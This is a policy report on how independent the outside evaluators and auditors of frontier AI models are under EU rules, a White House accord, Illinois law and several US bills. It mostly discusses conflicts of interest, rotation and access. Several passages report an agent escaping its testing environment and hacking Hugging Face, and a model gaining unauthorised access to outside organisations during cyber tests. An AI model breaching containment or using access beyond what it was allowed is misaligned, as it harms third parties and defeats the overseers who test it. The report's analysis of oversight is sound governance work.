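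After releasing a model, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish its criteria for selecting the evaluators. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

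This is close to the safe harbour researchers have asked for, but it comes from the code's rules on monitoring models after release. The rules on tests before release set no such deadline. Developers must pass on any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A contract like OpenAI's, which requires the company's written approval, could therefore keep a pre-release report from the public.

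### Tests by the AI Office and its experts

The AI Act also lets the EU choose the evaluator. Under *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, as reproduced by RGPD, the AI Office may test a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge its compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

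Some of these experts may come from the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for a developer or have a contract with one, and that their declarations of interest are public. The Commission's rules determine their pay. An expert who tests a model for the Commission therefore doesn't need the developer's goodwill to be hired again, though some may hope to work for a developer after their term.

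So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about external evaluation, among other things.

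The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions these requests but no evaluation under Article 92. Such an evaluation could still follow if the answers are insufficient. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

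The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wanted the Commission to copy the British AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than governments usually do.

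A right to test is of little use if officials don't know that something has gone wrong. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would help officials learn of such problems. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. This is less true of the code's signatories, who must justify to the AI Office their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable, though the public may see only a summary.

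### Notified bodies for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover particular uses of AI, such as identifying people by their faces or controlling a medical device. They don't require a notified body to test a frontier model before its release. Among high-risk systems, notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring, assess their own compliance.

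Article 31 nevertheless has independence rules that would suit AI evaluators. A notified body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or provide consultancy that could conflict with their independent judgment. The body must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability for its work.

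Article 31 restricts what else a notified body may sell, but makers normally choose their own notified body, as PIP did, so they can still look for a lenient one. Nobody can yet judge how well these rules work for AI because, as 高 reports, a 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

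### The audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the law, such as assessing the risks its service creates. Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, has three rules that the code of practice for AI lacks:

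- Auditors may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it starts, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it ends.
- They may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Their fees may not depend on the result.

The ban on related services is the most useful of these rules for AI. The ten-year limit is too long for AI, and no platform will have to change auditors under it until the 2030s, because the first platforms came under the rules in 2023.

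Platforms still choose and pay their auditors. They must also verify the auditors' abilities and independence themselves, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. A platform that wants a lenient auditor is a poor judge of that auditor's independence.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Brown described a lack of criteria for judging how algorithms behave. The independence rules could not have solved that problem, because even an auditor with no conflicts of interest needs to know what a good recommendation algorithm looks like. It is also hard to tell whether the rules made auditors more honest, because they apply to every platform that needs an audit, so there are no comparable audits done without them.

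### What the code leaves out

The table compares the main protections in all four sets of rules.

| Protection | Evaluators under the code | Experts appointed by the Commission | Notified bodies | Platform auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The developer | The Commission | Usually the system's maker | The platform |
| Advisory work | No specific ban | Panel members may have no contract with a developer during their term | Ban on conflicting consultancy | Ban on related services for 12 months before and after |
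| Limit on tenure | None | Two-year panel terms, renewable | None | Ten years in a row |
| Fees tied to results | No specific ban | The Commission sets panel members' pay | No specific ban | Ban |
| Access | Detailed standards for the model, data and time | Legal power to request access, including to source code | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | Relevant data and premises |

The code's general definition of independence may rule out some practices that the code does not name. For instance, a fee that depended on a good result would probably make an evaluator financially dependent on the developer. But a specific ban is easier to enforce than a definition, and EU legislators have already written such a ban into the Digital Services Act.

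The code also lacks most of the other protections common elsewhere. It doesn't require evaluators to rotate or carry insurance, a neutral body to assign them, two evaluators to test the same risk, or anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. The AI Office is considering some of these gaps for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a workshop in January. It asks whether these evaluators need rotation and cooling-off periods, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report.

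### Whether developers can avoid outside testing

The code's first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must have no reason to expect new dangers.

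This is a sensible rule for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, and it should not excuse a flagship model that is clearly more capable. But developers make the comparison themselves, and benchmarks can miss differences. Suppose Orrin's reference model and its new model each solve 78 of 80 hacking tasks, but the new one can also break into much better defended systems that the benchmark doesn't include. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, so Orrin should not rely on this comparison, but the AI Office would still have to notice if it did.

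The second exception is easier to abuse. It applies if a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The code doesn't specify what fee or publication terms the developer must offer. If Orrin offered a small fee and insisted on approving the report, Fernhill and its competitors might decline. Orrin would have to take the lack of an outside test into account when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable, but it would make that decision itself.

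The exceptions can also combine. As the code is worded, a developer that releases a model after failing to find a suitable outside evaluator can still complete the model's full risk assessment. It could then use that model as the reference for a later one, and neither would need an outside test. Stricter independence criteria could make this more common, because when fewer evaluators qualify, a developer can more easily claim that it found nobody suitable.

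Signatories that use either exception must justify it in their report to the AI Office. However, the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may learn that nobody outside the developer tested a model only after people have started using it. The public may never learn this, because the summary that developers publish doesn't have to explain why there was no outside evaluator.

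Most developers probably won't need the exceptions, because hiring a qualified evaluator that is likely to be lenient is simpler. The code does not require a developer to accept any particular evaluator. Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to the British institute would therefore comply with the code, as long as other qualified evaluators tested the model for the same risks.

The AI Office could make the second exception much less attractive without a new law. Whenever a developer reported a failed search, the AI Office could use its Article 92 powers to investigate the model's systemic risks and have the Commission appoint an expert to test it. A developer that had offered bad terms would then face an evaluator it had not chosen. The Office could also ask what terms the developer had offered, and publish a list of models released without an outside evaluation.

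## American laws, bills and the White House accord on outside AI auditors

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to hire an outside evaluator. The federal government relies instead on a voluntary accord in which six companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Illinois law requires audits from 2028, and Connecticut chose a small pilot. Members of Congress have made three proposals that are more ambitious.

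### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed the accord though it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Amazon and Microsoft have signed the code but not the accord.

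The accord originally set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

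This sequence is awkward because companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. Brown saw the same problem in audits of online platforms. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, which would create a self-review threat.

The accord's board committees may also meet too late to choose the auditors. In American listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires the accountants who audit the books, so that managers don't pick their own auditor. The accord's committees might not meet until January, after managers have chosen the auditors.

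Desai has criticised the accord for not defining independence, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The five commitments also do not specify what an auditor must examine, what access it gets or who will read its report. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a consultancy to check that its safety documents exist.

None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor appointed to meet the December deadline. If the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged by November satisfy the requirement, the deadline will change little there and more at any signatory without an evaluator.

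These gaps would matter more if the accord became binding, a step the White House is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Officials would then have to decide who counts as independent, and audit firms have a commercial interest in the answer. A rule that accepted only accredited firms would bring business to Desai's firm, Schellman, and might exclude a non-profit with better technical skills. Officials should therefore also consult people who sell neither audits nor models.

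### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual outside audits from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's results.

Applying the first rule in both directions makes sense. Accounting rules mostly address auditors who own shares in a client, but AI developers are often rich enough to buy their evaluators. If Orrin, the invented developer, bought a tenth of its evaluator Fernhill, the evaluator's managers would have a new reason to please Orrin.

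The ban on pay tied to results is easy to enforce, but it would not stop Orrin from replacing Fernhill after a critical report. An annual audit can also miss a lot, because a developer may release several models between audits. Unlike the accord, though, the law prevents a developer from avoiding outside scrutiny by hiring no auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act's annual audit

The FRONTIER Act would also make audits compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, and it now has two versions. Under the July version, developers' duties would depend on their size, according to the official *Section-by-Section Summary*. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish a report on it. Developers that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual audit. Those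 with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

The annual auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The July text before the US House of Representatives has the same two financial rules as Illinois. It also requires the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but it does not specifically ban advisory work. So Fernhill could probably sell Orrin $2 million of help with safeguards and still audit it, unless a court or regulator decided that the contract was a financial interest.

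Auditors would have a right of access to all the records, systems and staff they reasonably needed. The developer could require them to work on its premises and limit the notes and copies they took. These precautions protect secrets, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence to support its conclusions. An inspector re-examining the audit, as the PCAOB does in accounting, might have few files to review.

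Under the bill, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The bill is inconsistent about who would see the unredacted report. One clause gives the attorney general and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security access only to a redacted version. Another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should keep the second clause and drop the first.

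These rules do not cover some third-party model tests. A large developer's safety framework would have to explain how it uses a third party to assess whether its models might exceed its risk thresholds. METR and SecureBio do similar work. The bill sets no independence rules for the third party a developer uses, so Orrin could have its models tested by a company it partly owned, then hire an independent auditor to confirm that it had followed its framework. The auditor might criticise the arrangement, but the bill would not specifically forbid it.

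### Licensed verifiers

The independence rules for IVOs are less complete than those for annual auditors. The July bill leaves most of the IVO rules to the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write regulations on conflicts of interest and on reporting funding and revenue sources. Licence applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. But the explicit ban on pay tied to results covers only the annual audit, even though IVOs would assess the largest developers. Congress should extend the ban to IVOs instead of relying on a regulator to do so.

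The bill is much stronger on access. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models the developer uses only internally. A developer that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Refusing for a year could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that took in $5 billion over three years. A much richer company might accept that cost to hide a serious problem, but the government could also ask a court to order it to comply.

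The bill considers risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would be hard for an IVO to judge. Suppose Orrin expects its model to produce $1 billion of benefits, and the only danger is a disaster costing $100 billion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 0.5%, for an expected loss of $500 million, but fails if the chance is 2%. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those chances, and Orrin has an incentive to exaggerate the benefits. An IVO that wanted to please Orrin could easily find a defensible argument for passing the model.

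At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the plan. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within a week.

Simultaneous delivery prevents a developer from formally reviewing the report before the government sees it. But the bill does not mention drafts, so an independent verification organization (IVO) could still show the developer one informally. The regulations should require IVOs to keep a record of any such exchange.

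The under secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Of these American designs, this comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill requires neither random selection nor a different assessor. If the under secretary asked Fernhill to check its own work, Fernhill would probably repeat its mistakes, so a different IVO should do the further assessment.

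The public would see less than the government. Developers would publish a summary and a redacted version of each IVO report within 30 days. They could redact trade secrets, material affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or privacy, and their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is much too broad, because those mechanisms are most of what an IVO assesses. Orrin could use it to hide a whole chapter about a failing filter. Federal or state officials could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, who would have 30 days to decide. The bill doesn't give the IVO the same right, though it would know best which passages mattered.

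### Losing a licence

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Other grounds for revocation include losing its independence, departing from its approved plan and using obsolete methods.

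This gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but only if somebody is likely to discover its mistakes. Suppose Fernhill's licence is worth $25 million in future profits, and a critical report would certainly cost it Orrin's business, worth $4 million. A lenient report then pays unless the chance of losing the licence over it is more than 16%:

$$\frac{\$4\text{ million}}{\$25\text{ million}} = 0.16$$

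Catastrophes are rare, so waiting for one would produce a much smaller chance. Regular repeat assessments could raise it above 16%.

Because of the exception for problems that an IVO reported, Fernhill could protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make the important findings hard to spot among the trivial ones. The under secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

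Two features of the July bill would delay or limit the effect of even a very good IVO. The requirement to have an IVO would start up to a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take on work, so it might never start if nobody qualified. Developers could also release a model without a favourable report. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. For less urgent failures, the bill relies mostly on recommendations and publicity, which may change little, judging by what happened in Gujarat.

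The table compares the accord with the two kinds of outside check in the July bill. Illinois's bans on mutual financial interests and on pay tied to results match the bill's rules for annual auditors.

| Mechanism | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | No; the company hires its auditor | No; the developer chooses | No; the developer chooses among licensed IVOs |
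| Rotation | None announced | None | None |
| Ban on advisory work | None announced | No specific ban | No specific ban; regulations must cover conflicts of interest |
| Second evaluator | None announced | None | Not routine, but the government can order a repeat assessment |
| Licensing or inspection | None announced | Must be competent, but needs no licence | Federal licence and oversight |
| Liability | None announced | No special rule | Immunity from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm |
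| Publication | None announced | Redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days; full report goes to the government at once |

Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision keeps IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking.

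The largest known change is that the revised version would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on audits and verification for catastrophic risk, and its *Section-by-Section Summary* names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targeted. Under the revised version, Illinois could keep its audits, and Congress might learn from the state's experience which rules work.

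### Should developers choose among private verifiers?

The case for licensed private verifiers goes back to 2019, when Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set the results they wanted, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire an IVO.

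Supporters have a good point about methods, because a government that required a single test could lock in a bad one. The FRONTIER Act lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and requires them to explain how they will keep up with new models. Private organisations can also hire and pay staff more freely than a government department, which matters when only a few people have the right skills.

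However, competition improves a product in the ways customers care about. Orrin might value an IVO that finds dangerous flaws early, because an attack using its model could ruin its reputation. It might also value one that is quick, cheap and unlikely to delay a release. The public wants only the first kind, but Orrin chooses the IVO. The AI Frontiers essay on developers hiring their own referees makes this criticism and proposes that insurers choose evaluators instead.

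The closest precedent does not favour the bill. Gujarat's old system also let firms choose among officially certified auditors, and false reports were common even though it required firms to rotate auditors, which the FRONTIER Act does not. AI developers face more press scrutiny than textile factories do, and the bill would give IVOs far better access and probably better pay. But developers would still have a reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

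Congress could keep verifiers competing without letting developers choose among them. The under secretary already decides who gets a licence, so a short amendment could assign each developer a licensed IVO by lottery. The clearinghouse proposed through the Federation of American Scientists would do something similar. IVOs would then compete to qualify for a licence rather than to please developers. Developers would probably object to sharing secrets with a verifier they didn't choose, but the bill already lets them impose reasonable security rules.

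States have tried smaller versions of the idea. California's failed SB 813 would have had private organisations certify developers. An early version offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive, because an easily obtained certificate gave the same protection as a rigorous one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier from lawsuits but not the developer, which is better for victims.

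Connecticut's pilot, which allows up to five IVOs, could produce useful evidence if the state has different IVOs assess the same system without seeing each other's conclusions. Five IVOs would form ten pairs, so even ten two-way comparisons would cover every pair once and begin to show whether any IVO was consistently lenient. If each IVO only assesses the companies that hire it, the state will find it hard to tell a lenient IVO from one whose clients are careful.

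### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the three proposals, explain that it would place government evaluators, rather than private verifiers, inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

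A developer could not replace a government evaluator after a bad report or offer it a profitable contract for other work. Working inside the company would also help evaluators learn about internal models and incidents before the public did. This arrangement goes well beyond Europe's current practice of sending developers questions, and it ties testing to the release decision, which the FRONTIER Act mostly does not do.

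The government would still need enough skilled people. Placing three evaluators at each of six developers would require 18 people, not counting managers or specialists in biology and cybersecurity. The AI Office's evaluation unit had twice that many when enforcement began. These government evaluators would also need the same rotation and waiting periods between jobs as private evaluators who work inside a developer.

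Political pressure is a bigger worry here, because the government would both test the models and decide whether companies could release them. The PCAOB's recent overhaul shows that inspection bodies are vulnerable to such pressure. Publishing the evaluators' findings before the secretary decided would make interference easier to see, though some details would have to stay secret.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, but would rely on IVOs rather than the government's own testers. The choice of verifier would matter even more than under the FRONTIER Act, because a lenient report could help a dangerous model get approved as well as hide its flaws.

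Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, since most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. But the commerce secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could take just as long to bring in IVOs, because the government would have up to 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire an IVO. In the meantime, Congress could require the accord's six signatories to give their new auditors full access and to send the reports to the government unredacted. This would not need a new licensing system, and the companies have promised to have the auditors in place by 31 December.

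## Whether these mechanisms can work with so few evaluators

By the end of December, all six signatories of the White House accord should have an external auditor, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But only a few organisations can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and most independence rules would disqualify some of them.

### Who tests which risks

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and recent ones name some of the outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, says Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but describes outside work by METR and several others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Gray Swan, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports findings by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The table combines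 these with other tests of the two companies' models in 2026. It may omit some evaluators because developers do not always name them.

| Risk | Outside testers, with the models they tested |
|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol); Frontier Design Group (Mythos 5.1) |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | AI Security Institute (Opus 5); Irregular (several Claude models) |
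| Weak safeguards against cyber misuse | 10a Labs, Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs (Fable 5.1); AI Security Institute (GPT-5.5) |
| Hijacking by instructions hidden in web pages or files | Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Automation of AI research | METR (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1) |
| Misaligned behaviour | Apollo Research (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra); AI Security Institute (GPT-6 Astra) |

The table names nine organisations, but few of them could replace one another. For each model, it names at most one organisation that tested for biological risk. Only METR tested whether a model could automate AI research. It also reported on Mythos 5.2 in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) and had assessed the same risk for OpenAI's GPT-5. If a rotation rule made METR leave, the most likely replacement would be the AI Security Institute, which tested the autonomy of OpenAI's o3.

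The number of evaluators named also overstates how much testing they do. METR described its work on Mythos 5.1 as preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, half the time the EU's code suggests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, roughly two weeks' work for one person. Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with AI specialists for a 16-hour exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease, which covers only a small part of biological risk.

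Conflict rules could easily shrink this group. SecureBio helped build biology tests that Anthropic uses and is now one of Anthropic's named evaluators. Anthropic plans to retire one of those tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory. If SecureBio judged whether Anthropic's biology testing was adequate, it would have to decide whether Anthropic was right to drop a test it had helped build. This is a self-review threat, but a rule that excluded SecureBio would remove one of the two biological testers in the table.

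When several developers rely on the same evaluator, its problems can affect all of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the EU has asked Anthropic about intrusions into three outside organisations, which happened during 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the evaluator Irregular that left test computers connected to the internet. Irregular has also tested OpenAI's models, so suspending it would deprive both companies of a cybersecurity tester. A regulator might therefore hesitate to suspend even a careless evaluator.

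### Six developers and eight evaluators

Suppose six developers each need a biological test of their models every year. There are eight evaluators, but only Fernhill, Marlow and a third, Tarn, can test for biological risk. Each of these can serve three developers at a time, which gives nine places for six developers. Some of those places then disappear:

- Fernhill designed safeguards for two developers, Orrin and Pell, so it may not test either.
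- Marlow's only qualified lead assessor owns shares in a third developer, Dace, and cannot sell them yet, so Marlow may not test Dace.
- Tarn has promised all its time to a government for the next two years.

Six places remain for six developers. Orrin and Pell can use only Marlow, Dace can use only Fernhill, and the other three can use either. All six developers can still get a test if Marlow takes one of those three and Fernhill takes the other two.

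A lottery can work here, but the official should draw from the three complete arrangements that fit the evaluators' capacity. Tossing a separate coin for each of the three developers with a choice would probably fail, because five of the eight possible results give one evaluator too many clients. Orrin, Pell and Dace would still know their evaluator in advance.

Rotation fails for three of the six developers, Orrin, Pell and Dace, because each has only one eligible evaluator. When the evaluators' terms end, Orrin and Pell must leave Marlow, and Dace must leave Fernhill, with no other evaluator available. Two full evaluations of each developer would need 12 places, but only six exist. A French-style joint audit would need fewer places, but it also requires two eligible evaluators per developer, so it would fail for the same three.

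The table shows how two changes would help.

| Rule | As described | Tarn becomes free | Fernhill and Marlow lose their conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eligible evaluator per developer | Works, with no places to spare | Works | Works, with no places to spare |
| Lottery | Works, but three results are predictable | Works | Works |
| Rotation | Fails for three developers | Works | Works |
| Two full evaluations | Fails, with 6 of 12 places | Fails, with 9 of 12 places | Fails, with 6 of 12 places |

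Double evaluation fails first, then rotation, while a lottery works even in the worst case. Removing the conflicts makes rotation workable again, just as adding a third evaluator does. Removing them would take time, because Marlow's assessor must be able to sell the shares and Orrin and Pell must replace the safeguards that Fernhill designed, but it would not require training new biologists.

The same rules might work sooner for cyberattacks. If the other five evaluators could each test three developers' models for this risk, they could carry out 15 evaluations, enough to cover all six developers twice. Rules should therefore depend on the supply of evaluators for each risk, not on the total supply.

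Orrin could also use the conflict rules to get rid of a critic. If it disliked Marlow's last report, it could offer Marlow a small advisory contract, which would disqualify Marlow. Orrin would then have no eligible evaluator and might claim the EU code's exception for failed searches. This is another reason to bar evaluators from advising any frontier developer, including those they don't currently test.

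### What happened in the market for large audits

Large companies face a similar shortage of auditors. Since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, they have had four very large audit firms to choose from instead of five. Suppose a European bank will consider only those four. Its present auditor has reached the legal limit on tenure, another designed its financial controls, and a third handles its taxes. Only the fourth can take the job, and it can charge more because it has no competition. The bank could get a second bidder by ending the tax contract well before the new audit begins.

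Regulators mostly responded by making limits on tenure and fees more flexible. EU countries may extend the ten-year limit, and the international accounting code lets an audit firm that depends too heavily on one client keep auditing that client with outside approval. The bans on auditors designing their clients' financial controls have no comparable exception for a lack of alternatives.

This order of priorities is reasonable because an auditor who stays too long may become too trusting, but one who checks its own design has a conflict from the start. Someone other than the company must also decide whether an exception applies, whereas a developer can invoke the EU code's exception for failed searches first and explain later.

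Attempts to add more large auditors have been less successful. Britain dropped its plan to give smaller firms a share of large audits, and the European Capital Markets Institute found that the EU's reforms did little to increase competition. AI regulators should therefore not assume that demand alone will produce enough evaluators, or that a temporary exception will soon become unnecessary.

### Strict rules now, or more evaluators first

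One view is that strict rules would leave too few evaluators, so governments should begin with disclosure and inspections. Brundage and colleagues partly support this view. They warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting, and that excluding everyone who owns shares in a developer could leave too few experts. They would allow exceptions to independence rules if evaluators justified and prominently disclosed them.

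The opposing view is that weak early rules determine which evaluators grow. A firm that sells both tests and safeguards can use its profits to hire scarce experts and outgrow a firm that sells only tests. By the time legislators want to ban selling both, most of the experts may work for firms that would lose money from the ban. EY's failed split shows how hard it can be to separate businesses that depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern. By the end of 2026, before the field grows much further, they want progress on ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they audit.

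Nobody has measured how many AI evaluators would leave under stricter rules, so neither side can prove its case. But the rules differ greatly in how many evaluators they exclude, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A ban on pay tied to results excludes only evaluators who refuse a fixed fee. A ban on new contracts to design safeguards costs evaluators some income, but they can keep testing. Governments can introduce both bans immediately.

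By contrast, rotation and double evaluation require more qualified people, whatever the existing evaluators agree to do. Introducing them before there are enough such people would lead to exemptions, or to unqualified evaluators signing reports. A ban on owning shares falls in between, because it excludes only people who cannot sell theirs. For now, it should cover everyone who leads an evaluation or judges its results, but not those who do narrow technical tasks and disclose their holdings.

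Disclosure and inspections should start now as well, but they cannot replace the bans. An inspector can find that Fernhill ran too few tests, but would struggle to show that Fernhill did so to protect an advisory contract.

### Government testers and private ones

Public institutes could fill some of the gaps. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine systems for checking high-risk products and companies, most of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. They propose three steps for deciding who should audit:

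1. Judge how critical the audit is, based on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the difficulty of checking the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. The more critical the audit, the more the auditor's independence matters.
2. Ask who has the skills, staff and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

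Governments are heavily involved in checking aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, where failures can be catastrophic and there are few companies to inspect. Private organisations do most checks of radio equipment and company accounts, where there are many more audits and the information is less sensitive. For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, take part directly in tests for critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings or sensitive information. Private firms could run standard benchmarks and audit developers' governance and most of their security, under public supervision.

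Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the work. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with new models, and that private auditing prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI oversight. These are fair objections to having governments do all the testing, but they are weaker for biological weapons, where there are few private testers and the most important results may be too dangerous to publish.

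The research on the nine systems does not settle the dispute. It shows who audits in each industry but not how well they do it, and it assumes that a system works better when the type of auditor suits the industry. Its estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing is also rough. The estimate is based partly on scaling other agencies' staffing to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024, and the research acknowledges that an industry's size does not determine how many audits it needs.

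Their more useful estimate is that some tests might need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about one threat. At a dozen people per test, covering the four risks in the EU's code at six developers simultaneously would take 288 people. An evaluator of last resort would need 36 people if it only had to test the three developers that rotation leaves without a biological evaluator in the example. The AI Office's whole evaluation unit had that many people when enforcement began. Staggering the tests could reduce the number needed to 12.

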